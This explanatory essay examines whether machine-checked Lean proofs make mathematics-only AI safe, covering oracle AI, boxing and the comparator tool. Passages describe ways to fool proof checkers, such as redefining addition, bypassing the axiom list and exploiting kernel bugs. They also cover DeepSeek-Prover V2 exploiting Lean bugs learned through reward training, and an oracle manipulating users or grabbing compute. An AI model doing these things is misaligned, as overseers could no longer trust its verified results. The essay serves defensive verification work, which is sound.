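# Machine-checked proofs as a reason to think mathematics-only AI is safe, and the limits of that reason

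## How a proof checker works

A proof assistant is software that lets people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, and then checks the proofs. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two examples. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013, originally to prove computer code correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post about Lean's history on the blog Computational Complexity. Mathematicians have since built Mathlib, a large shared library, on top of Lean, and AI models now write much of the new Lean code.

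Some writers on AI safety argue that an AI system that does only mathematics is safe, because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so the system's output cannot mislead anyone. Whether this argument holds for a particular system depends on what the checker has checked. A very small theorem can show this.

### One theorem, from source text to verdict

This one follows an example in Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, with the names changed:

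```
theorem sandwich (r s : Prop) (hr : r) (hs : s) : r ∧ s ∧ r := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hr
  apply And.intro
  exact hs
  exact hr
```

The statement comes before the `:=`, and the proof comes after it. In the statement, `r` and `s` stand for any two propositions, `hr` is an assumed proof of `r`, `hs` is an assumed proof of `s`, and `∧` means "and". The statement therefore means that if r is true and s is true, then "r and s and r" is true. Lean keeps statements separate from proofs. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for newcomers, warns that anyone can define the statement 2 + 2 = 5 in Lean and give it a name without proving anything.

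The symbol `∧` is shorthand for `And`, which is defined in Lean's library. Under that definition, the only way to prove "a and b" is to give a rule called `And.intro` a proof of a and a proof of b. If the library defined `And` differently, the same line of text would mean something different. The formal statement therefore consists of the line, every definition it uses, and every definition those definitions use. A reader can look all this up in a minute for `And`, but it takes longer for the equations of fluid motion.

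The indented lines are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. `apply And.intro` splits the goal into two, first `r` and then `s ∧ r`. `exact hr` proves `r` using the existing assumption `hr`, and the remaining lines prove `s ∧ r` in the same way.

Lean processes this text in stages, which Lean's reference manual sets out. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. Then the elaborator, the part of Lean that fills in whatever the author left implicit, runs the tactics and translates the result into a much simpler core language. What comes out is a proof term, a complete proof written as a single expression. The command `#print sandwich` displays it:

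```
theorem sandwich : ∀ (r s : Prop), r → s → r ∧ s ∧ r :=
fun r s hr hs => ⟨hr, hs, hr⟩
```

The angle brackets abbreviate `And.intro hr (And.intro hs hr)`, which contains none of the script's tactics. The textbook also gives a shorter script for the same theorem, and it produces the same term.

The proof term then goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether to accept a proof. In Lean's logic a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a value of that type, much as 5 is a value of the type "natural number". Checking a proof therefore means working out the type of an expression and comparing it with the type that the author declared. Here the kernel can work from the inside out:

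- `hs` has type `s` and `hr` has type `r`, so `And.intro hs hr` has type `s ∧ r`.
- `And.intro hr (And.intro hs hr)` then has type `r ∧ s ∧ r`.
- That is the declared type, so the kernel accepts.

If the term had been `⟨hs, hs, hr⟩`, its type would have been `s ∧ s ∧ r`, and the kernel would have rejected it because the types didn't match. The kernel also makes some routine checks, such as whether an earlier theorem already has the same name, but *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, identifies this comparison as the step that determines whether a proof is correct. In larger proofs, the kernel may have to unfold definitions and do some computing before the two types match. The proof of 1 + 1 = 2 can be a single word, `rfl`, because the kernel computes both sides and finds them equal.

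Lean shows two blue check marks beside the theorem if the proof passes, or an error if it doesn't. According to Lean's guide to validating proofs, the marks mean that the kernel has accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and the files it imports.

### Axioms

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can declare one, even a false one. *Axioms*, a chapter of the Lean manual, declares as an axiom that `False` holds, then proves 2 = 5 in one more line. Lean cannot test whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest, but it tracks which axioms each proof depends on, directly or through other theorems. The command `#print axioms` lists them.

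Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms:

- `propext` (propositional extensionality): two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a construction merges the objects that some relation links, as a clock face merges 1 o'clock and 13 o'clock, the merged objects really are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: from the bare fact that a type has at least one member, one may obtain a member, without any recipe for finding it.

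The manual describes these axioms as known to be consistent. The theorem above uses none of them, and neither does 1 + 1 = 2, which Colboubrani (2025) posted on the Lean forum as an example of a theorem that depends on no axioms. The law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false, does depend on `Classical.choice`.

The list can also include `sorryAx`. Lean users write `sorry` where a proof is still missing, and Lean treats the missing piece as an axiom so that they can continue with the rest. The blue check marks can appear on a theorem whose own proof is complete but which relies on another theorem that contains `sorry`, and `#print axioms` will then list `sorryAx`.

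### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a finite string of symbols. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of length 100, and interesting proofs are far longer. A program could try every string in order of length and would eventually find a proof if one existed, but the search would take too long to be practical. If the statement had no proof, the program would run forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can tell in advance which of the two will happen.

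Mathematicians face this difficulty too, even though they don't search blindly. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London looking back on a career in software verification, writes that someone working with a proof assistant never knows how close they are to finishing. A minor lemma may turn out to need extra machinery, which they then have to carry through every theorem that depends on the lemma, or a subtle flaw in a definition may make the result false as stated.

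The finished proof term does not record why the author chose a step or how many others failed, and the kernel does not use that information. It applies fixed rules to one expression. This mechanical check can still be slow, because comparing types can involve heavy computation, and an ingenious user can craft input on which Lean's type checker never halts. Lean's developers say that, as far as they know, this has happened only when someone caused it deliberately. A check that never finishes accepts nothing, so the logic remains sound.

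### Why the kernel is small

The parser, the elaborator and the tactics are large, complicated programs, and users add new tactics all the time. Some of this code is bound to contain errors. Most of those errors are harmless because every tactic has to produce a proof term, which the kernel checks and rejects if it is faulty. Lean's developers state that bugs in tactics do not threaten the system's soundness. Nor do mistakes by an AI model that writes the tactics or a person who guesses, since the kernel checks those proofs too.

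People in the field call this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. Rocq follows it too. Its tactics build a proof term piece by piece, and its kernel type-checks the result. A smaller kernel is easier to inspect closely, so Lean's developers keep jobs out of it where they can. Before the kernel checks a proof, the elaborator has to spell out the details that an author left implicit and the reason why each recursive definition terminates, so the kernel doesn't have to work them out. The official kernel is written in C++, and the language it checks is simple enough that other programmers have written independent checkers in Rust and in Lean itself.

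A user must still trust that the logic is consistent, that the kernel implements it correctly (kernels can have soundness bugs), and that the hardware works. The elaborator also translates the statement as well as the proof, and a small kernel doesn't help if the translated statement isn't the one its author intended.

### The loop between a model and a checker

Until recently, formal proofs took so long to write that most mathematicians avoided them. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a rule of thumb from 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes one working week. AI models have changed this through a simple loop. Someone fixes a formal statement, the model writes a proof, Lean elaborates it into a term, and the kernel checks the term. If anything fails, the model receives Lean's error messages, which include the goals still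 unproved, and tries again. The loop ends when the kernel accepts a proof or the budget runs out. Failed attempts use up only computing time. Donaldson calls the combination "a marriage made in heaven", since the checkers contain no AI and the model's output does not have to be trusted.

Cook has run the loop by hand with Anthropic's model Claude, doing nothing but pasting in the error messages. A set of identities about rotations in space went through after four rounds. A more abstract theorem, a general form of the partial fractions that students meet in calculus, took 11 rounds, and the code that finally ran still had five sections marked `sorry`. One of the gaps in that code stands for the claim that zero and a prime have no common factor. Every prime divides zero, so no further round could have filled it. (In this run Claude had also written the formal statement itself, which is a different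 arrangement from proving a statement that someone else has fixed.)

In large projects, software runs the loop. For its 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a system called Prove2Me, which divides the work into "cards" with one theorem statement each. The cards are linked in a shared graph that shows which theorems depend on which. A proof is added to a card once the system has accepted it.

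### Three results from 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. The remaining task was to write a proof that a machine could check, and a community project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had been working on this since 2024. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude finished the task in 11 days, working largely on its own. The result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, depends only on the three standard axioms, and also passed two external checkers.

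In the Navier–Stokes problem, the mathematics itself was new. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can: under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unbounded speed in finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT‑6 Astra, then formalised and verified it in Lean in 17 hours. Cook estimates that the same formalisation would take 132,800 person-hours, using the old rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and supposing that each of the paper's 166 pages is 20 times as hard. Comparing a person's working hours with a machine's elapsed hours somewhat overstates the machine's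 advantage, but the gap is enormous however it is measured.

Then in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found together with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof came as a library of roughly 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain them. Two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed it the next day. Experts could vouch for it without reading all the code because they could leave the proof to the checker and spend their own time on the statement and the axioms.

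### Mathematics-only systems and theorem oracles

All three results came from general-purpose models or from agents with wide access to tools. OpenAI's agents, for instance, could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. A mathematics-only system is a narrower kind of AI system, meant to work only on mathematical problems. It might still write papers, propose definitions, suggest which theorems are worth proving, or explain its proofs to people.

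A theorem oracle is a mathematics-only system whose sole output is an answer to a formally stated question, released only if a checker accepts the proof. An early version appears in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue in which Alice and Bob discuss how far a very capable AI would have to be restricted before it was safe to consult. Alice first proposes an AI that only answers questions. After several rounds of Bob's objections, she arrives at a machine that writes proofs of theorems chosen in advance, in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The proofs go into a verifier, which outputs 0 or 1 and is then destroyed with thermite. The humans never see the proof. An output of 1 means that the theorem has a proof, while 0 means only that the verifier did not receive a valid one. Since a 0 doesn't show that the theorem is false, anyone who wants to settle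 a question either way also has to submit the negation.

A commenter on Arbital, the site that hosted the dialogue, points out that such a box is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The equivalence holds only if proof length is capped. Whether a theorem has a proof within that length can then be written as a formula, and any values that make it true encode a proof.

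## The argument that checked proofs make an AI system safe

Alice's machine, with its single bit and its thermite, is the most cautious version of the argument. Most people who make the argument want a more useful system, such as one that outputs its proofs so that others can build on them. They start from how mathematicians treat proofs by strangers.

In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician imagines receiving a letter in unfamiliar handwriting, supposedly containing a proof, from Erode, a city in southern India. Srinivasa Ramanujan, who sent his theorems to Cambridge in similar letters, was born there. Working through the proof might take weeks, and the mathematician can't judge it by the author's name. If the letter comes with a Lean file that the kernel accepts, it hardly matters whether the author is a genius, a crank or a language model.

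Duede and Davey give a philosophical version of this argument in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. A priori knowledge is knowledge that doesn't rest on observation, with mathematics as the standard example. They argue that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken gained such knowledge from a computer in 1976, when they proved that four colours are enough for any map, because their program only automated human forms of reasoning. They think modern neural networks are too opaque to provide a priori knowledge in this way, but that users can still gain it if the network is connected to a proof checker that automates the way people check proofs. On their account, this works even if the network is entirely opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to check by hand.

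In its strongest form, the argument begins with the claim that a very capable AI system is dangerous largely because people will act on output they can't judge for themselves. The system may be mistaken or may be trying to mislead them, and the more capable it is, the less likely they are to notice. In mathematics they don't have to notice, because no system, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of a false statement, and a small, fixed program called the kernel can tell valid proofs from invalid ones. People can therefore use the theorems without knowing anything about the system's motives. This protection doesn't weaken as systems become more capable, the way human review does, because the kernel keeps applying the same rules.

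### Five premises

This moves quickly, and it relies on a good deal besides the kernel. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. An accepted proof is a valid proof.
2. The formal statement means what its readers think it means.
3. The readers receive nothing that the system has chosen, beyond the truth of that statement.
4. A true theorem does no harm.
5. The system has no other effect on the world.

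The conclusion follows from these premises. By premise 5, the system can affect the world only through its output, and by premise 3, readers learn from that output only that a certain statement is true. Premises 1 and 2 ensure that the statement is true and is the one the readers had in mind. By premise 4, this knowledge harms nobody. But if any one premise fails, someone can come to harm even if the other four hold.

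Engineers who calculate bridge loads might want to replace a slow formula with a fast one, so they ask an AI system to prove that the fast one never gives a lower load. If the proof checker's kernel has a soundness bug and the system exploits it, the checker accepts a proof of a false inequality and the engineers build a weak bridge.

They can build the same weak bridge even with a perfect kernel. Suppose whoever wrote the formal statement left in an assumption that there is no traffic on the bridge. The inequality may then hold, and the proof may be valid, but it doesn't apply to a bridge in use. A mistake in a definition can be just as bad. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the file defined "prime" as "odd", the proof would take one line, because any even number n is the sum of the odd numbers 1 and n − 1.

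Even if the kernel and the statement are both correct, the proof could come with a page of English explanation that the kernel has not checked, and that page could advise the engineers to install a certain program. Even without any English, a theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the system chooses which one the engineers see.

Premise 4 can fail even with a one-word answer. Suppose someone submits a short procedure and asks whether it factors large numbers quickly. The system returns only "yes", after a checker has accepted the proof. The answer is correct, and the person now knows that the procedure will break any cipher that relies on factoring being slow.

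A system can also do damage while it works. Searching for proofs takes computing time, and a system that broke into other people's computers to get more of it might still return valid proofs. The kernel would not detect the break-in, because it checks only the finished proof term.

A proof checker alone therefore supports only premise 1, and people have to secure the other four in some other way. Alice's one-bit machine comes close to guaranteeing premise 3, but premise 4 then depends on the people who choose the theorems, and premise 5 depends on whoever builds the box.

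### From oracles to proof-writing machines

The argument grew out of an older proposal to build an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. *Superintelligence 15*, an instalment of a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises how Bostrom distinguishes an oracle from a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign, which pursues its objectives in the world on its own. A pocket calculator counts as a narrow oracle. Bostrom thought that an oracle might be useful even if its goals didn't match its owners' goals, but that people might misuse even an oracle that worked as intended.

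Supporters of oracle AI mainly hoped it would give researchers more time. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) explains that some supporters thought an oracle would let researchers put off the problem of giving an AI the right values, and could meanwhile answer technical questions about how to design safe agents.

The obvious worry was that an oracle would manipulate its users. Sarma and Hay quote an earlier paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, which warned that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world" in return for power or liberty. Researchers proposed sealing off the hardware, allowing only yes-or-no answers, running the oracle in a simulated world, or resetting it after every question so that it couldn't manipulate its users over a long series of answers. A theorem oracle restricts answers further by adding a proof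 checker.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, thought the whole idea of an oracle rested on a confusion. In a passage that *Superintelligence 15* reproduces, he argues that even a system that just answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, though people who propose oracles tend to assume it doesn't. The system has to plan what to learn, choose an answer from all possible responses, and perhaps improve its own code. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, he calls a powerful optimiser that doesn't share human values "a very scary thing", even if it only wants to answer questions.

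This is an objection to premise 5, and it applies to theorem provers too, because a system looking for a hard proof has to choose subproblems and decide how to use its resources. Still, a program can choose subproblems without aiming to affect the outside world, as chess programs do. Yudkowsky gives a reason not to assume premise 5, but he does not show that a strong theorem prover would violate it.

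Sarma and Hay narrowed the proposal to mathematics. They considered everyday question-answering systems, such as IBM's Watson and Wolfram Alpha, poor candidates for rigorous analysis because they work so differently from one another. They looked instead at computer algebra systems, which differentiate, integrate and solve equations for scientists, and described them as primitive oracles for mathematics. These programs compute answers without proving them and have known design flaws, so Sarma and Hay wanted to connect them to proof assistants.

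Their safety case was fairly modest. They thought that flaws in a mathematical oracle carried no inherent risk if people used it only for mathematics, but became dangerous if the oracle was one component of a larger, more general AI. The larger system might exploit the flaws to give answers that are hard to verify, as part of an intricate plan unknown to its users. A robust mathematical component would leave it fewer weaknesses to exploit. They did not claim that mathematical output is safe whatever system it comes from.

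Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, made the bolder claim that people can use even an inscrutable AI if they require it to supply proofs, because anyone can validate a proof whether or not the system that wrote it is aligned. Their example of a trustworthy checker is the one for Metamath, a proof system so simple that its verifier takes only 300 lines of Python. They mostly wanted the AI to write proofs about software and hardware, with humans deciding what the proofs had to establish. They relied on the checker for premise 1 and on people for premise 2.

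In 2025 the AI company Morph called the idea "trustless alignment" and summed it up as "The proof is in the output." *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a newsletter on formal methods in AI safety, replied that this is boxing, not alignment. Boxing means policing the boundary between an AI and the world, which an aligned AI would not need. The distinction matters here because a box must be secure along its whole boundary, and a proof checker guards only one opening in it.

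The same newsletter reports a related criticism of another project, Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI. Critics say that preventing such a system from acting as an agent would require banning loops and the commands that let one program start another. Anyone can put a question-answering model in a loop, feed its answers to other software, and get an agent. So whether premise 5 holds depends on both the model and what people connect to it.

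By 2026 the tools were good enough, and some people were making the argument for a more everyday purpose. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, starts from a worry raised in a research group that language models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim the text, trust it and move on. A colleague had noticed students who were sure they had found something but couldn't explain why. Miranda proposes that the verifier check the answer while people check the question. For example, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is hundreds of pages long, but the theorem fits on one line. If the proof is in Lean, a reader has to check only that the Lean statement matches that line.

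Miranda acknowledges that people still have the hard job of understanding the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. A reader who skims those is no better off than before, and Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof at all. The division of labour therefore works best where the definitions are few and familiar, as they are for Fermat's Last Theorem.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) extends the approach to software that AI agents write without human code review. By default, the project trusts no agent, solver or translation. Much of it concerns certificates. When a SAT solver reports that no values make a formula true, it can supply a certificate, which a separate program checks. The agents built such checkers and proved them correct, and one is as fast as the fastest unverified checker of its kind. The paper also warns that agents can just as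 easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software. According to the paper, people still have to trust kernels, compilers, a few parsers and the specifications, and it considers the specifications and the tools that enforce them the weaker part.

### What the argument gets right

All these proposals rest on a sound piece of logic. Kang and Kim (2026) set it out in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* by contrasting two forms of claim. Let R(a, w) be a relation that a program can decide in finitely many steps, where a is a problem and w is a candidate answer.

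- A Σ₁ claim has the form ∃w R(a, w), which means that some w passes the check.
- A Π₁ claim has the form ∀w R(a, w), which means that every w passes the check.

The letters come from an older notation that used the sum sign for "some" and the product sign for "every", since "some" works like an endless "or" and "every" like an endless "and". The subscript 1 means there is one block of such quantifiers.

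"This statement has a proof" is a Σ₁ claim. For the theorem `sandwich` in the previous section, a is the statement, w is a proof term, and R(a, w) holds if w proves a. The term `⟨hr, hs, hr⟩` passes the check, so a proof exists, no matter how many other terms would fail or whether this one came from a textbook, a language model or a random-number generator.

"This program never misbehaves" is a Π₁ claim. Consider a program P that keeps a bank account. The balance starts at 0, customers deposit and withdraw whole numbers of pounds, and the program refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance. Misbehaviour means a balance below 0. Write Viol(P, x, s) for "P, run on the list of transactions x for s steps, has produced a balance below 0". Anyone can decide this for a particular x and s by running the program. Safety is the claim that it never happens:

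∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

A tester who tries a million lists and never sees a negative balance has confirmed this claim only for those lists. An untested case can still fail. A well-known example from arithmetic is the formula n² + n + 41, which gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39. A tester who stopped there would have seen it pass all 40 tests, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Kang and Kim treat a claim as either assured by a derivation or not assured at all. This standard is stricter than that of ordinary engineering, where a million passed tests are good evidence that the next ordinary transaction will go well. Those tests are much weaker evidence if someone is looking for an input they missed.

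A proof can settle the claim, and it usually relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that no step can break, and that rules out misbehaviour. For the account program, the invariant is "the balance is 0 or more". The balance starts at 0, a deposit can't lower it, and the program rejects any withdrawal that would take it below 0. By induction on the number of steps, the balance never drops below 0, whatever the customers do. The proof covers infinitely many cases without checking each one.

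Nobody can check every state of a real computer, even though its memory is finite, because n bits of memory can have up to 2ⁿ states and n is in the billions.

Searching for a safety proof is again a search for a single example, because one accepted proof settles a claim about all cases. The search won't always succeed, since an unsafe program has no correct safety proof and some safe programs have none in whatever theory people are using.

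Kang and Kim also show that a better model doesn't change what the checker can settle. Suppose a model proposes proofs, a sound checker tests them, and the pair answers "no" when a fixed budget runs out. Every "yes" is correct, but however good the model is, the pair answers "no" to infinitely many statements that have proofs. If there were only finitely many of these mistakes, a programmer could correct them with a table, and the resulting procedure would sort all statements into provable and unprovable. Church and Turing proved that no such procedure exists. A better model only finds more proofs within the budget.

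The argument is right that an accepted proof can be trusted regardless of what one thinks of the system that wrote it. But "this system is safe" is a universal claim, covering everything the system will ever do. Each accepted proof in Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem settles one existence claim, and no number of them can prove that Claude will never misbehave.

### Four conditions on a proof of safety

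Suppose that someone does write a proof that a program is safe, and a checker accepts it. According to Kang and Kim, four conditions must hold before this guarantees anything about the running system:

1. The verifier is sound, so whatever it accepts really is a proof in the theory that it implements.
2. The theory is consistent.
3. The mathematical definitions are adequate, so the formal version of "safe" matches what people mean by it.
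4. The schema is adequate. The schema specifies which part of the real system each symbol in the model stands for.

The proof establishes none of these. In the bank example, "the balance never drops below 0" is a poor definition of safety if one customer can empty another's account. The schema can fail too. The model uses whole numbers of any size, but if the bank's computer stores the balance in 32 bits, a deposit that takes the balance above 2,147,483,647 may turn it into a large negative number, even though the theorem is still true of the model.

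A consistent theory can prove false statements, but not false Π₁ statements, so consistency is enough here. Suppose the theory proved the account program safe when it wasn't. Then some list of transactions would lead to a negative balance after a finite number of steps. The theory can prove the result of any finite calculation, including running the program on that list, so it could also prove the program unsafe, which would make it inconsistent.

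A theorem in pure mathematics needs no schema, because it doesn't describe anything installed on a server. The other conditions still apply. Premise 1 needs soundness and consistency for a valid proof to establish a truth, and premise 2 includes the need for adequate definitions. Nothing on Kang and Kim's list corresponds to premises 3, 4 and 5, because the list concerns whether a proved statement holds of the thing it describes, not how the proof's author behaves.

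A long record of correct verdicts doesn't prove that the kernel accepts only valid proofs or that the theory is consistent, because both are claims about all cases. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory may be able to prove it, but then the same question arises about the stronger theory. However, thousands of theorems share one kernel and one theory, so people can concentrate their scrutiny there instead of starting afresh with each result. Someone who wants to rely on a single proof needs only the verdict on that proof to be right, and they can run it through a second checker.

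## Checking a proof from an untrusted source

Lean's developers have published a procedure for checking a proof from an untrusted source. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four checks. They range from glancing at the editor to running a tool called comparator, which can check the proof with several kernels. How many checks a reader needs depends on whether the proof might be malicious.

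An honest proof is a real attempt to prove the theorem. It may contain mistakes and buggy tactics, but no code that is clearly there only to bypass the system, such as the option `debug.skipKernelTC`, which turns off the kernel's check. A malicious proof contains code written to mislead the reader, exploit a bug or compromise the reader's computer. Lean's developers treat AI-generated proofs as malicious until somebody has reviewed them.

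An AI model could learn to exploit a bug in Lean without wanting to deceive anyone. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), a proposal on the Lean forum, describes how. Companies often train provers by rewarding them for each proof that Lean accepts. A model that tries millions of things may stumble on a bug, and the training then teaches it to use the bug again. In 2025 a forum member noticed that some of the published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover V2, a Chinese model, were invalid for this kind of reason. The proofs relied on an old version of Lean, which sometimes filled the gap with `sorry` and gave no warning when a search tactic called `apply?` failed.

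### Check marks, axioms and lean4checker

The blue check marks, which show that the kernel has accepted a proof, are enough for everyday work. They rule out unfinished goals, a `sorry` in the theorem's own proof, accidental bugs in tactics, and proofs that Lean is still checking in the background. Readers who rely on the marks still have to trust that the statement means what it appears to mean, that whoever wrote the imported libraries was honest and checked their own statements, and that nobody has secretly added a bad axiom.

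The command `#print axioms` reveals bad axioms by listing every axiom a proof depends on. If it lists no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and the file wasn't written to deceive, then neither the proof nor anything it depends on has gaps. Running the command would have revealed the problem with the DeepSeek proofs.

An axiom with `_native` in its name is harder to judge. It means that Lean compiled a calculation into machine code, ran it, and accepted the result without a kernel check, which can be much faster than computing it in the kernel. The proof then also depends on Lean's compiler, which is far more complicated than the kernel. In July 2025 the company Harmonic announced Lean proofs of Olympiad problems that relied on this shortcut, and Kim Morrison checked the uses by hand and concluded that they were fine. Niels Voss recounts the episode in a discussion that Rute (2025)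 started, in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, by asking how the community should judge proofs by outsiders and AI systems. A reader who wants a stricter check has to ask for a proof without native evaluation, because the external checkers can't repeat the calculation without access to the compiler.

A determined author can also bypass the axiom list. Tactics are programs, and a program can write a theorem into Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. In September 2023, Jannis Limperg used code of this general kind to produce a proof of `False` that `#print axioms` did not flag.

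The tool lean4checker closes this gap. When Lean builds a project, it stores the finished definitions and proofs in `.olean` files. The tool reads those files and runs their contents through the kernel again. This checks theorems that skipped the kernel the first time, as well as theorems that got through because Lean failed to track the kernel's state while processing several proofs at once. Lean's developers recommend running the tool automatically as part of every project's routine tests.

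lean4checker still relies on the `.olean` files being well formed, and an attacker could craft one that isn't. A bigger problem is that users have to build the project before they run lean4checker, and building it runs the author's tactics with whatever access the user has. Voss pointed out that a Lean file could install a virus that makes Lean accept certain proofs from then on. Any later check on that computer would be weak evidence that a proof is correct.

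Rute's own example needs no virus. With the names changed, it goes like this:

```
local instance swapped : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem strange : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes the plus sign mean multiplication. The second proves that 1 times 0 is 0, which is true, so the kernel correctly accepts it. The file builds without errors, lean4checker passes it, the axiom list shows nothing unexpected, and Lean displays the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. A reader would notice the redefinition in two lines of code, but in a project with thousands of files, it could be in any of them.

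### Comparator and the challenge file

Rute therefore asked for an official tool that would compare a submitted proof with a statement written by someone else. Volunteers had already built two prototypes. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, later built comparator, originally for a series of competitions in which language models write Lean proofs.

According to the manual, this level of checking should be necessary only in high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards, and "unaligned AI". But the developers also recommend comparator whenever there is a chance that a proof is malicious, which by definition includes unreviewed AI proofs. Anyone who argues that a system is safe because Lean checks its proofs should therefore mean that comparator checks them, since the blue marks are not enough.

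A trusted party begins by writing a challenge file, which contains the statement and leaves out the proof. For the small theorem used earlier, the file would need one line:

```
theorem sandwich (r s : Prop) (hr : r) (hs : s) : r ∧ s ∧ r := sorry
```

A settings file names the theorem and lists the axioms that a proof may use. The untrusted party then sends a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation in Lean's package index, describes what happens next:

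1. Comparator builds the challenge and then the solution, each in a sandbox, which restricts what the running code can do. The code can read files but can write almost nowhere outside the project's build folder. If the tactics hide anything nasty, it runs here.
2. It exports both results to a plain format that contains definitions, statements and proof terms. This also happens in a sandbox.
3. It takes every definition that the challenge's statement uses, directly or through other definitions, and checks that the solution has exactly the same one.
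4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It puts the whole solution through the Lean kernel. With the setting `--paranoid`, which the manual prescribes for possibly malicious proofs, it also uses other kernels.

The last three steps happen outside the sandbox, where the author's code no longer runs. Rute's trick fails at step 3 because the plus sign means addition in the challenge and multiplication in the solution.

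The solution can contain any number of new definitions and lemmas, as long as they don't change the statement. The reader doesn't have to read them, which saves a lot of work when a proof is long. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 26 times as long, but a mathematician who runs comparator on it has to read only the challenge file.

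Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, and comparator guarantees much less for these. Suppose someone wants to know whether a conjecture is true. They write a challenge that asks for a proposition X and a proof that the conjecture holds exactly when X does, expecting the solver to choose "true" or "false" for X. A solver can instead define X as the conjecture itself, and comparator then accepts the trivial proof that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. According to the documentation, a person or another program should therefore check every solution of this type. A theorem oracle can avoid the problem by accepting only complete statements, so that someone who wants a yes or a no submits the conjecture and its negation as two challenges.

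The manual lists five kernels that come with Lean: the official one, two verified kernels called con-leche and con-ron, a partly verified one called lean4lean, and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. A false proof has to get past all the kernels in use, which is much harder if their authors worked separately. But Lean's page on lean4lean describes it as derived directly from the official kernel and likely to share some of its bugs. Old copies are also a weakness. In July 2026, a false proof passed both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, as de Moura reported in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

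### What the reader still has to trust

Even after comparator accepts a proof, six assumptions remain on the Lean Language Reference's list:

- Lean's logic is sound.
- Comparator's own code, which passes the data from one stage to the next, is correct.
- The sandbox is secure.
- No single bug affects all the kernels at once.
- The challenge file contains no human error, and the way it presents the theorem doesn't mislead.
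- The user has met all the requirements for running comparator.

Comparator's documentation requires that the user has never tried to compile the solution file before, because its code might have altered the challenge file. This requirement is easy to break, since opening a Lean file in an editor can be enough to run its code. A reader who opens an AI system's proof to see whether the blue marks appear may therefore have already spoiled the strictest check. Someone with an untrusted proof should start with comparator instead of working up from the weakest of the four checks, and should preferably run it on a machine where the file has never been opened.

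The sandboxing program has a known vulnerability, and part of the command that the documentation gives for running comparator guards against it. A theorem oracle could reduce the risk from sandbox flaws by sending finished proof terms in the exported format instead of Lean source code. A proof term is data for the kernel to check, so nobody would have to run the oracle's tactics. The receiving program would still have to read a file from an untrusted source, which is a smaller risk.

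No program can check the assumption about the challenge file. Comparator proves that the solution answers the question in the file, but people have to make sure it is the question they meant to ask. This works well when they can write the question in advance. In the benchmark described in Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, for example, people write the statements once, in trusted files, and comparator alone decides whether a model has solved each problem. In research, the AI system often supplies the statement as well as the proof. For ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, the model that found the arguments also wrote the Lean versions, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

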